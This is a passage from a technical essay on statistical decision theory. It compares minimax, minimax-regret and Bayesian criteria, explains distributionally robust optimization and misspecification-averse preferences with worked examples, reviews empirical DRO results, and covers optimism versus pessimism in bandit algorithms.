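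To bring the maximum risk of the sample proportion down to 0.00207, the inspector would have to test 121 parts, so the minimax estimate saves 21 tests for anyone who must meet that limit. But the minimax estimate is less accurate on good batches. If 2% of the parts are defective, its typical error (the square root of the risk) is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the sample proportion. An inspector who used it and found no defects would report a defect rate of 4.5%.

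The sample proportion has the lower risk whenever $p$ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. For an inspector with a prior, the comparison depends only on the root-mean-square distance of $p$ from one half. The sample proportion has the lower average risk if that distance exceeds about 0.21. The distance is 0.29 for someone who considers every value of $p$ equally likely, and higher still for someone who expects few defects.

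The minimax estimate's trade-off gets worse as the sample grows. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) compares the minimax estimate with the sample proportion for a very large sample. With 100,000 observations, the minimax estimate has a maximum risk only about 0.6% lower than the sample proportion's, and it does better only if $p$ is between roughly 0.46 and 0.54. If $p$ is 0.2, its risk is 55% higher. Savage concluded that minimax is at best a rule of thumb.

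### Savage's ladder and Chernoff's butcher

Savage had a more basic complaint about Wald's form of the rule. Suppose the owner of a ladder thinks it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury that counts as a loss of 10 if it is not. A free test gives the right answer 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who follows the test expects to lose $0.99\times1+0.01\times10=1.09$, while an owner who throws the ladder away always loses 1. Minimising the maximum loss therefore means throwing it away whatever the test shows, unless the test never passes a defective ladder.

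Savage thought this absurd and restated the rule in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best act for the true state. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Obeying the test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound, so an owner who minimises maximum regret obeys the test.

In the inspector's problem, risk and regret are the same because a perfect estimate has zero loss at every $p$. In machine learning they usually differ, because some distributions have noisier labels than others, and even the best model has a high loss on the noisier ones. The standard DRO objective uses loss, the version that Savage rejected. DRO users avoid the most serious part of the ladder problem because their ambiguity set depends on the data, while Wald's maximum is taken over every possible $p$ regardless of the data.

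Regret also has a flaw. Setting the test aside, suppose a film crew offers to use the ladder in a stunt. The owner would gain 12 if the ladder is sound and lose 20 if it is defective.

| Act | Regret without the offer (defective, sound) | Regret with the offer (defective, sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away | 0, 2 | 0, 13 |
| Use | 9, 0 | 9, 11 |
| Stunt | – | 19, 0 |

Throwing the ladder away has the lowest maximum regret until the stunt is offered, and then using the ladder does. An owner who can't randomise would decline the stunt but still change the original decision because of it. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. In Savage's version, a customer at the butcher's notices that there are geese and so buys a duck instead of a chicken.

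Minimising maximum loss and minimising maximum regret each violate a reasonable requirement that the other meets. The first requirement is that adding an option nobody takes should not change the choice. The second is the independence axiom, under which mixing every option with the same further option should leave the ranking unchanged. Minimising maximum loss meets the first but violates the second, as hedging in Ellsberg's urn showed. Minimising maximum regret violates the first but meets the second, because if a coin toss decides between each option and a common act $h$, then $h$ adds the same amount to that option and to the best one available, so it cancels and every regret halves.

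Averaging over a prior meets both requirements. Savage argued that little else can, because a consistent ranking of acts that respects the sure-thing principle practically amounts to having personal probabilities. Someone who ranks procedures by their worst case must therefore give up one of the requirements, and which one depends on whether they choose to work with loss or regret.

### A rule for people who disagree

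Savage nevertheless found a use for minimax regret that doesn't require anyone to have unusual preferences. He considered a group that must act together, whose members want the same things but hold different probabilities. Each member can use their own probabilities to work out how much a proposed act would lose compared with the act they think best. The group then picks the act for which the largest of these losses is smallest.

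In Savage's example, Peter and Paul must jointly bet on the result of a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. They may first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. The minimax plan is to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each is happy to agree, because each thinks the chance of a misleading sample is below one in a thousand. Without the sample, the best compromise would be to toss a coin.

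On this reading, Chernoff's objection is much weaker. A committee about to order chicken may well switch to duck when it learns that some members would like goose. We can also treat the inspector's problem as a dispute among experts, each sure of a different $p$. The risk function then gives each expert's expected loss, and the minimax estimate makes these losses equal.

Savage recognised the rule's limits. It gives a view held by one member as much weight as a view held by fifty, and members can gain by misreporting what they believe. In many applications the group is imaginary: a single researcher tries to satisfy every opinion that colleagues might reasonably hold. Once everyone's opinions are known, at least one member will probably want to abandon the rule, and members of an imaginary group are free to do so because they never agreed to it.

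The group reading supports a worst-case objective in DRO when the distributions in the ambiguity set are the actual opinions of parties who must accept one model, such as hospitals that share a diagnostic tool and disagree about their future patients. Even then, the group would need to minimise regret, whereas the usual DRO objective minimises loss. The group reading does not cover a ball that a lone engineer draws around a sample, because the ball represents nobody's opinion. Savage himself came to expect less of the minimax theory of statistics. According to Giocoli, he called it "an acknowledged failure" in 1961, and the preface to the 1972 edition of his book lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

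### Judging a method before the data arrive

Manski (2019) defends Wald's approach in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. Economists usually estimate a model and then act as if the estimate were exact. Manski argues that they should judge any such method by its risk function across every state of the world they consider possible.

The main objection comes from Bayesians such as James Berger, who called it "rather bizarre" to average over data that did not occur. An inspector who has found two defective parts wants to know what those two parts indicate, and how the estimate would have performed with sixty defects seems irrelevant. Manski replies that people who design an experiment must compare methods before they have data, so they have to consider data sets that may never occur. He adds that conditioning on the data requires a credible prior, which people often lack. Bayesians disagree about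 which default prior to use in that case, and the choice affects the decision.

The first reply supports using risk functions but not judging procedures by their maximum risk, because a designer with a prior can average each function over that prior instead. The second reply bears directly on the worst-case criterion but doesn't favour it over other criteria. Manski accepts that there is no clearly best way to choose among procedures when none is better than the others in every case.

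Manski himself prefers minimax regret, and medical trials illustrate why. Suppose an existing treatment cures half of all patients and a new one might have any cure rate. Never prescribing the new treatment guarantees a cure rate of 50%. Any plan that prescribes it after good enough trial results has some chance of prescribing it when it is in fact worse, so the plan's worst case is below 50%. A doctor who maximises the minimum cure rate therefore ignores the trial, just as the ladder's owner ignored the test. Minimax regret, by contrast, comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial, at least in common trial designs. Manski argues against Chernoff that breaking an axiom matters only if it reduces welfare, and that a minimax-regret choice need never be worse than another option in every state.

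### The least pessimistic forecast that is rarely too low

None of this explains why a worst-case objective should use a ball around the sample. The best explanation is a theorem in *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2021). The paper starts from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a chosen decision to perform worse than estimated from the data.

Suppose that cases fall into finitely many types and that the user has $n$ independent examples, with empirical distribution $\hat p$. A method assigns a forecast cost $\hat R(\theta,\hat p)$ to each decision $\theta$, and the user takes the decision $\hat\theta$ with the lowest forecast. The forecast can be any continuous function of the decision and the empirical distribution. Out-of-sample disappointment is the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the forecast:

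$$\Pr_p\big[\,R_p(\hat\theta)>\hat R(\hat\theta,\hat p)\,\big].$$

Ordinary training does badly by this measure. For a fixed decision, the average cost in the sample is typically too low about half the time, however large the sample. Van Parys and colleagues require the disappointment to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to first order in the exponent, under every possible $p$:

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\Pr_p\big[\,R_p(\hat\theta)>\hat R(\hat\theta,\hat p)\,\big]\le -r.$$

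A method could meet this limit by forecasting absurdly high costs. So they look for the least conservative method, the one whose forecast for its chosen decision is lowest for every possible sample. They prove that this method exists and that its forecast is

$$\hat R_r(\theta,\hat p)=\max\{R_p(\theta): I(\hat p,p)\le r\},\qquad I(\hat p,p)=\sum_i \hat p(i)\ln\frac{\hat p(i)}{p(i)}.$$

This is DRO, where the ambiguity set is a ball in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) with radius equal to the required rate $r$. The worst case over this ball follows from the limit on disappointment and is not assumed in the set-up.

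The proof uses Sanov's theorem, a standard result on rare events. If the true distribution is $p$, the chance that a sample looks like some other distribution $p'$ is roughly $e^{-nI(p',p)}$. The ball method can disappoint only if $p$ lies outside the ball, which requires $I(\hat p,p)>r$. This happens with probability at most about $e^{-rn}$, so the method meets the limit.

If a rival method gives a lower forecast for some sample $p'$, the ball around $p'$ contains a distribution under which the rival's decision has an expected loss above that forecast. Adjusting this distribution slightly gives one strictly inside the ball, at a distance $r_2<r$, for which the same is true. Under the adjusted distribution, samples close to $p'$ occur with a probability of about $e^{-r_2n}$, and the rival's forecast is too low for all of them. Its probability of disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly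 than the limit allows.

The direction of the divergence affects which distributions the ball contains. Much of the earlier work on DRO measured it in the reverse direction, which limits the ball to distributions over types of case already in the sample. The theorem's version also admits distributions with types that the sample happened to miss, since any of those distributions could have produced the data.

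The result concerns large samples. For a finite sample, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the disappointment is at most $(n+1)^d e^{-rn}$, where $d$ is the number of types. With two types and $r=0.03$, that bound falls below 5% only after about 520 observations. If cases vary continuously, the finite-sample bound is unavailable, and the method may need a tiny upward shift in its forecasts to meet the limit on disappointment. The theorem also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons for using DRO, overfitting to a small sample and a change in the data after training, and the theorem addresses only the first.

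### A reliable forecast is not yet a good decision

Suppose a firm tests 100 parts from a cheap supplier and finds 20 defective. Each defective part costs the firm 10. A second supplier charges 2.50 more per part and never delivers a defective one. In the sample, the cheap supplier's defects cost an average of 2.00 per part, so ordinary training chooses that supplier. With $r=0.03$, the worst defect rate in the ball is about 30.9%, so the forecast cost of defects is 3.09 per part. The DRO user therefore pays the extra 2.50 for the reliable supplier. Because each part is either defective or not, a standard inequality limits the probability of disappointment to at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

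But the firm can have an equally reliable forecast without changing supplier. Van Parys and colleagues note that adding any positive constant to the sample average makes its disappointment shrink exponentially. Here, a surcharge of 1.23 is enough to meet the same 5% limit, and it raises the forecasts to 3.23 for the cheap supplier and 3.73 for the reliable one. Since the surcharge is the same for both, the firm still buys the cheap parts. If the true defect rate is 20%, it pays 2.00 per part, while the DRO user pays 2.50.

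So we get DRO by asking for the lowest reliable forecast, not just any reliable one, since 2.50 is less than 3.23. Van Parys and colleagues call the true expected cost the natural measure of a decision, and minimise an upper bound on it because the true cost is unknown. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021), which extends the approach to data that arrive as a dependent sequence, describes the true cost and the disappointment as "in direct competition". Kuhn and colleagues distinguish disappointment from excess risk, which is the gap between the true cost of a decision and that of the best one. A bound on excess risk would better suit a user who mainly wants good decisions.

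The guarantee may require a pessimistic forecast however much data accumulate. In the theorem $r$ is fixed, so the ball never shrinks. After a million tests with 20% of the parts defective, the DRO user would still forecast 3.09 for the cheap supplier and buy from the reliable one, although hardly any doubt about the defect rate remained. The firm could instead set $r$ to $3/n$, which keeps the disappointment at 5% or less in this example. After 10,000 tests, the forecast for the cheap supplier would be about 2.10, and the firm would buy from it. However, the theorem's proof that the ball is optimal covers only a fixed $r$.

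### What justifies wanting the guarantee

Formally, a risk function is an act. The unknown $p$ is the state of the world, and the expected loss at each $p$ is the act's outcome in that state. Ranking procedures by their highest risk therefore means applying maxmin expected utility with the set of all priors over $p$.

The inspector's estimates even show the characteristic pattern of ambiguity aversion, in that no single prior yields them all. With 100 tests, the minimax estimate is the posterior mean under a Beta(5, 5) prior. With 10,000 tests, it is $(X+50)/10{,}100$, the posterior mean under a Beta(50, 50) prior, which is about a third as wide. An inspector who would use minimax in both cases behaves as if planning a larger sample were evidence that $p$ is close to one half.

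Yet an inspector whose contract caps the expected squared error for any batch would make the same choices for an ordinary reason.

For large samples, the ambiguity aversion does not come from requiring the limit on disappointment to hold "under every possible $p$". Suppose a user has a prior that rules nothing out and asks only that the disappointment averaged over that prior shrink as fast as $e^{-rn}$. As $n$ grows, the distributions with the slowest decay dominate the average, so this user needs the same ball as one who insists on the limit for every $p$. Someone who follows all of Savage's axioms could therefore impose the requirement, provided that they had a use for the lowest reliable forecast.

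A firm that bids for work at a fixed price does have such a use, because it loses customers if its forecast is high and loses money if it is low. So does a department with a fixed budget, which may have to halt a project if costs overrun. The forecast itself affects their outcomes, and DRO is a sensible way to produce it, though a firm that could put a price on lost bids and overruns should minimise their expected total cost instead. A published guarantee can also help readers who don't share the author's prior, as when a regulator must approve a method that companies with very different data will use.

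A user with no contract, budget or reader of this kind has a weaker case for a worst-case objective. Suppose the inspector learns that the defect rate was almost always below 5% in 500 earlier batches. An inspector bound by the contract still has to keep the minimax estimate or test 121 parts. An inspector who only wants accurate estimates should drop it, because its typical error in such batches is more than twice that of the sample proportion. If that inspector keeps it anyway, the choice needs a normative defence.

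## Decide whether a wrong model is reason enough for a worst-case objective

The inspector's guarantees assume that defects occur independently, so that some defect rate $p$ correctly describes every sample. Suppose instead that the machine makes parts in runs of five, each run either all sound or all defective. A sample of 100 consecutive parts then contains only 20 independent runs. If half of all parts are defective, the minimax estimate has a risk of 0.0103, five times the maximum the inspector guaranteed for every $p$.

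An inspector who knows the defect rate and correctly assumes that defects are independent still can't predict whether the next part will be defective. This uncertainty within a known model is called risk. If the inspector is right about independence but doesn't know the rate, they face ambiguity about which of the possible models is true. If defects come in runs of five, the independence assumption is wrong, and no defect rate makes the model true. This is misspecification, which means that none of the models under consideration is true.

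Almost every practical model is misspecified. If that alone justified a worst-case objective, hardly anyone who uses one would have to defend ambiguity aversion.

### A price on departures from the model

In 2001 the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a criterion for people who have a best model but don't fully trust it. It is a case of variational preferences in which the reference distribution is the person's model $q$ and the imaginary opponent pays $\lambda$ times the relative entropy $I(p,q)$:

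$$V(f)=\min_{p}\,\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\lambda\, I(p,q)\}.$$

The price $\lambda$ is high for someone who trusts the model and low for someone who doesn't. The opponent's best reply multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{-u/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Bad states therefore gain weight. Putting this distribution back into the formula removes the minimum:

$$V(f)=-\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big].$$

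If an act yields a utility of 0 or 10 with equal probability and $\lambda=10$, the opponent raises the probability of the bad state from 0.5 to about 0.73, which lowers the expected utility from 5 to 2.69. The penalty adds back 1.11, so the act is worth about 3.80. It would be worth 4.88 with $\lambda=100$ and 0.69 with $\lambda=1$.

In terms of loss, the criterion becomes $\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_q[e^{h/\lambda}]$. This ranks models by the average of $e^{h/\lambda}$ under a single distribution, with no opponent, so it looks like expected utility for someone who finds large losses disproportionately bad. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) showed that, given at least three disjoint events that the person considers possible, the entropy-penalty preferences (with expected utility as a limiting case) are the only variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing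 principle. If every bet is on events without known odds, nobody can tell these preferences from expected utility by watching choices.

The difference appears when some odds are known. Ellsberg's urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, and the reference model gives each colour a probability of one third. If the opponent may distort all three probabilities, a bet on black is worth the same as a bet on red, and Ellsberg's pattern disappears. The pattern returns if the opponent must leave black at one third and can distort only the chances that the other 80 balls are all red or all yellow, which start out equal. With $\lambda=10$, black is then worth more than red (3.33 against 2.79), and red-or-yellow is worth more than black-or-yellow (6.67 against 6.12), as in Ellsberg's choices.

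A user who trains with an entropy penalty around a single data distribution is usually in the first situation, since the opponent may reweight every case. That user can defend the objective without ambiguity aversion by arguing that a loss of 20 is more than twice as bad as a loss of 10. This argument would hold even if the model were perfect, so it doesn't cover someone who would raise $\lambda$ after the model passed new checks, because that person is using $\lambda$ to express trust in the model.

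### Several models, none of them trusted

Hansen and Sargent's criterion starts from one model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set $Q$ of "structured" models, which have some scientific or economic motivation. Their example is a policymaker who has several climate models and suspects that all of them are wrong. Every other distribution is "unstructured": it has no theory behind it and serves only to show what could happen if the structured models are off. The criterion is

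$$V(f)=\min_{p}\,\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\Big\},$$

where $c(p,q)$ is the charge for the distance between $p$ and $q$. The opponent pays nothing for a structured model and more for a distribution further from all of them. If the charge is $\lambda$ times relative entropy, the criterion applies the Hansen–Sargent formula to each structured model and takes the lowest result.

For the act that yields 0 or 10, suppose the bad state has probability 0.5 under one model and 0.6 under another.

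| Structured models | Value if fully trusted | Value with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 5.00 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 4.00 | 2.91 |

Moving down the table adds ambiguity among models, and moving right adds the fear that none of them is true. If the decision maker fully trusts that $Q$ contains the true model, the criterion is maxmin expected utility over $Q$. Someone who uses plain maxmin therefore worries about which model is right but not that all of them may be wrong, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call misspecification neutrality.

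The axioms describe two rankings of acts. The first is a "mental" ranking, which may leave many pairs unranked. It places $f$ above $g$ only if $f$ does at least as well starting from each structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. The second ranking governs choices and must rank every pair. A consistency axiom requires choices to follow the mental ranking wherever it ranks the pair. A caution axiom settles the remaining comparisons between an uncertain act and a sure outcome in favour of the sure outcome, which produces the minimum over models. Two coherence axioms give the structured models their special status. For instance, if two acts almost surely have the same result under every structured model, the person must be indifferent between them. Further axioms link the rankings for different sets of models, so that if one act dominates another under the full set, it still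 does after some models are discarded.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also had to weaken the independence axiom further than Gilboa and Schmeidler did. Certainty-independence, the axiom behind maxmin, implies that halving the stakes halves an act's value. Under the entropy penalty with $\lambda=10$, an act with utilities of 0 and 10 at equal odds has a value of 3.80. Halving the utilities to 0 and 5 gives 2.19, which is more than half of 3.80, because the opponent has less to gain from distorting the odds when the stakes are lower. They prove that anyone who keeps certainty-independence must fully trust the structured models, meaning that only those models and mixtures of them affect choices.

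### Has ambiguity aversion gone, or only moved?

The criterion separates two worries that maxmin treats as one, but it keeps an aversion to uncertainty in both. One of the axioms on the mental ranking, convexity, requires that if two acts are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. When the ranking compares every pair of acts, this amounts to the uncertainty aversion that Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed. The axiom therefore applies in full even to a person with a single structured model, who faces no ambiguity among models.

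Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call one person more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever the first takes an uncertain act over a sure outcome, the second does too. They prove that, under their main criterion, when two people have the same structured models, being more averse to misspecification is equivalent to being more averse to uncertainty. A lower $\lambda$ thus has the same effect on choices as a stronger dislike of unknown odds. They present their analysis as purely normative, and I think they are right. It defends caution towards wrong models and leaves the user to decide how much caution to have.

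That defence has to explain why model error should count as bad news. A model that gives the bad state a probability of 0.5 may be too low or too high. If the user thinks the true probability is as likely to be 0.27 as 0.73, the expected utility is still 5, even though the model is certainly wrong. To get 3.80, the user must give extra weight to errors that understate the probability of the bad state.

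There is sometimes an ordinary reason to use a worst-case objective, such as the optimizer's curse, which more data drawn from the same wrong model won't remove. An engineer can estimate how large the effect is by comparing past forecasts with results, and can correct for it without being averse to ambiguity.

Defenders of worst-case objectives reply that nobody can average over all the ways a model can be wrong. A prior over models normally gives the probability that each one is true, which makes no sense if none of them is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading the prior as the probability that each model is the closest to the truth. They also show that someone who drops the caution axiom can average over the structured models with such a prior. But the penalty around each model remains, and it is still unclear what should determine its size.

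### Letting the evidence set the price

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, ties the price to how well the models have explained past data. The agent updates a prior over the models by Bayes' rule and ranks acts by the average of their Hansen–Sargent values. The agent is therefore neutral towards ambiguity among models and cautious only about their being wrong. After $t$ observations the price is

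$$\lambda_t=\frac{c\,t}{\mathrm{LLR}_t},\qquad \mathrm{LLR}_t=\ln\frac{\text{highest likelihood among alternative distributions}}{\text{highest likelihood among the agent's models}}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how tolerant the agent is, and the alternatives come from a wider class that includes the true distribution. (Lanzani's $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of the penalty weight.) If some distribution outside the agent's models keeps fitting the data better, the log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to $t$ and the penalty weight settles at a finite level. If the models contain the truth, the ratio per observation shrinks to zero, the penalty weight rises without limit and the agent's caution disappears.

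Lanzani uses a coin to show what can go wrong without such caution. An agent can bet on heads or tails, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or stay out and get 0. The agent's two models put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.4, but the true chance is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits better, so a Bayesian who trusts the models comes to believe it and bets on tails for ever, losing an average of 0.2 per toss.

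With the evidence-based price, the log-likelihood ratio settles at about 0.081 per toss, so the price settles at 0.62 if $c=0.05$. A bet on tails is then worth $-0.47$ under the 0.4 model, and the agent does not bet. If the true chance of heads had been 0.4, the price would have kept rising, and the agent would have bet on tails and won an average of 0.2 per toss.

Lanzani proves a general version of both results. For a suitable $c$, the agent's average payoff comes close to what they could guarantee against every outcome and, if their models are nearly right, also close to the best possible payoff. In some decision problems, a rule that is systematically more lenient or more demanding than this one fails to meet at least one of these standards. Because both standards concern performance, the argument defends the penalty on instrumental grounds, and it is a better defence than the axioms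 provide.

The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes many problems where people learn only about the options they try. The value of $c$ must also suit the decision. With $c=1$, the price in the coin example would be 12.3 and the agent would keep betting on tails.

Caution is also not the best remedy here. Betting on heads is the most profitable act, but the cautious agent never does it. The exponential-weights algorithm, with the three acts as its experts, would earn at least about 0.185 a toss over 10,000 tosses, because it scores the acts by their results and doesn't need a model of the coin. In another of Lanzani's examples, caution makes an error worse. A buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for more already bids too low. After noticing that the model fits badly, the buyer may bid even lower, because a bid of zero has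 a certain result.

### What a bound on deployment loss is worth

Many users of DRO would skip the axioms and rely on the upper bound that a worst-case loss provides, which holds whatever their preferences. They expect the deployment distribution, $p_T$, to differ from the one that produced the training data. Unlike guarantees against sampling error, the bound covers this change if the user makes the ambiguity set large enough to contain $p_T$.

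But, as with the guard's plans, every choice of parameters has such a bound, including those ordinary training would select. Take the firm that found 20% of a cheap supplier's parts defective and chose the reliable supplier because its ambiguity set included defect rates of up to 30.9%. Suppose the cheap supplier's defect rate changes after the firm signs a contract.

| Defect rate after the change | Cost per part, cheap supplier | Extra cost per part, reliable supplier | Is the rate in the set? |
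|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.50 | Yes |
| 24% | 2.40 | 2.50 | Yes |
| 30% | 3.00 | 2.50 | Yes |
| 40% | 4.00 | 2.50 | No |

Both bounds hold in the first three rows (3.09 for the cheap supplier and 2.50 for the reliable one), but the cheap supplier costs less in two of them. The reliable supplier, which is the robust choice, is better only if the rate rises above 25%. A firm that wants low costs should therefore estimate the rate, which can't be read off the bounds, and buy from the reliable supplier if the estimate is above 25%.

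In the last row the cheap supplier's bound fails. With the reliable supplier the firm is still safe, but only because that supplier never delivers a defective part. In general a robust decision has no such protection outside the set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out how the guarantee weakens when the set is a Wasserstein ball. They bound the excess loss, the gap between the decision's loss in deployment and the lowest achievable there. Leaving aside terms that don't depend on the radius, the bound is

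$$L\times(\text{distance from } p_T \text{ to the ball})+(\text{a penalty that grows with the radius}),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as a case changes. Ordinary training has no penalty, but $L$ multiplies the whole distance from the training distribution to $p_T$. A larger radius reduces the first term and raises the second. These are upper limits, so even a lower total for DRO wouldn't prove that its actual loss is lower.

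A simulation by Li and colleagues shows that coverage does not guarantee better performance. A shop stocks two products with an average demand of 50 each and has room for 105 units. Unsold stock costs 1 a unit, while running short costs 3 a unit for the first product and 5 for the second. Average demand then moves by a known distance in a random direction, and the DRO user sets the radius to that distance. Over 500 random directions, DRO tended to have lower losses than ordinary training as the shifts grew, but not in every direction. It ordered more of the second product, whose shortages cost more. That helped when demand for the second product rose and could hurt when demand rose mainly for the first.

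They also tested what happens when the user misjudges the size of the shift. The true distance was 16, and the assumed distance ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO performed similarly to ordinary training for small assumed shifts and increasingly worse for large ones, even though the larger sets contained the new distribution.

A user can also allow for a shift without a worst-case objective. Robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues compare with DRO, sets an acceptable loss $\tau$ and looks for the decision whose loss rises above $\tau$ most slowly as the shift grows. It did better than DRO when demand rose mainly for the second product and the user had badly underestimated the shift. When the distance of the shift was known but its direction was random, it did worse overall than ordinary training. So a user who is sure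 the model is wrong still needs to know something about how it is wrong before choosing a remedy.

### Tests on shifted data

Early tests in deep learning focused on groups. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group if it relies on a shortcut in the data that doesn't work for that group. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among groups that the user defines in advance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes group DRO as a standard tool for raising accuracy on the worst group. In 2021 Koh and colleagues, and separately Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested methods in environments that differed from the training data. Those tests are closer to what a user worried about a wrong model needs to know.

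Recent results on tabular data, such as customer or loan records, are mixed. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) compared a new worst-case method with ordinary training and several older DRO methods on 14 datasets, with 15 runs. The new method did best on more datasets than any other. But the researchers chose datasets with features that suit DRO, namely a marked shift between training and test data, rare classes or extreme outcomes. The result shows that a worst-case method can do best under these conditions, but not how often users meet them.

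*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison. It covers changes in the mix of groups in a population, and gives a mean and a worst score for each method on five datasets. The DRO methods below had no information about each case's group. CVaR-DRO concentrates on the share of cases with the highest losses, and the other two use balls around the training data. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, has no worst-case objective.

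| Method | Mean score, average of five datasets | Worst score, average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| DRO with a χ² ball | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| DRO with a Kullback–Leibler ball | 69.03 | 43.22 |

All three DRO methods lowered the mean score. Two of them raised the worst score above that of the ordinary network, but only the χ² ball beat XGBoost. The Kullback–Leibler ball had the lowest worst score in the table, so a worst-case objective can fail even by the measure it seems designed for. The Kullback–Leibler ball's results also varied widely between datasets. Its worst score was 59.74 on one dataset, compared with 50.11 for the ordinary network, and 19.39 on another, compared with 28.52.

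Suppose that a user will get the worst score with probability $r$ and the mean score otherwise. The χ² ball scores 3.15 points higher than the ordinary network in the first case and 2.14 points lower in the second, so it has the higher expected score only if $r$ exceeds about 40%. It beats XGBoost only if $r$ exceeds about 62%. A user who cares mainly about the group that fares worst, for reasons of fairness or law, can ignore this calculation, because the χ² ball meets that ordinary standard better than the alternatives in the table.

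Ordinary training also tends to hold up under moderate shifts when tight constraints leave few possible decisions, according to *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026). In the supplier example, there are only two options and their costs differ clearly, so the defect rate can rise from 20% to 25% before the ordinary choice becomes the wrong one. A model with millions of adjustable parameters has no such margin, because a small change in the distribution usually changes the best parameter values slightly.

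Users can run a similar test on their own records. A hospital with ten years of records can train on the first five years and test on the sixth, then train on the first six and test on the seventh, and so on. Randomly held-out cases wouldn't work because they come from the same distribution as the training data. Testing on later years gives the hospital five real shifts on which to compare ordinary training with robust training at several radii. Five is a small sample, and next year may bring a change unlike any of them. But if the robust model did worse in all five tests, the remark that every model is wrong gives the hospital no reason to expect it to do better next year.

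## Choose optimism or pessimism by whether the learner can collect more data

The hospital can test a predictive model on old records because the model's predictions would not have changed what happened to those patients. The records are less useful when a model chooses treatments, because they show results only for the treatments doctors gave. The hospital must then decide how to rate a treatment its doctors have rarely tried. A worst-case objective gives it a low rating, but some standard learning algorithms rate every option by its best case. Designers choose between the two mainly based on whether the learner can collect more data, which suggests that neither choice expresses a preference for or against unknown odds.

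### The index rule

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. A learner faces several options, called arms, and each pull of an arm yields a random reward. An index rule gives every arm $i$ a score and picks the arm with the highest one:

$$\text{score}_i=\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_i$ is the number of pulls in that average. The typical error of an average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, so the second term is large for arms with little data. A positive $\alpha$ favours uncertain arms (optimism), and a negative $\alpha$ penalises them (pessimism). If $\alpha=0$, the rule is greedy and uses only the averages.

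| Arm | Average reward | Pulls | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Optimism and the greedy rule choose B, and pessimism chooses A. Any $\alpha$ below $-0.25$ changes the choice to A. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, implies that an arm's true mean has at most a 14% chance of being above its optimistic score and at most a 14% chance of being below its pessimistic one. Researchers therefore call these scores upper and lower confidence bounds.

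Pessimism is a worst-case objective whose ambiguity set contains every combination of true means between the bounds. It picks the arm with the highest lower bound, so it avoids B much as many people avoid the bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. Optimism uses the same set but picks the arm with the highest upper bound, like a bettor who prefers unknown odds.

### Why optimism pays online

Suppose the learner will make 1,000 more pulls and see the reward each time, and that A's true mean is 0.50. If B's true mean is only 0.40, the optimist wrongly starts with B. After 29 more pulls that average 0.40, B's score drops below 0.60 and the learner goes back to A, returning to B only now and then. By then it has lost 2.9 in reward. If B's true mean is 0.70, the pessimist wrongly pulls A and never corrects the mistake, because pulling A produces no data about B, whose score stays at 0.10. The pessimist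 loses 0.20 on every pull, or 200 in all.

A short calculation shows that this difference is general. Let $b_i$ be the distance from an arm's average to either bound, and suppose that every true mean lies between its bounds. Then

$$\text{optimist's loss per pull}\le 2b_{\text{chosen}},\qquad \text{pessimist's loss per pull}\le 2b_{\text{best}}.$$

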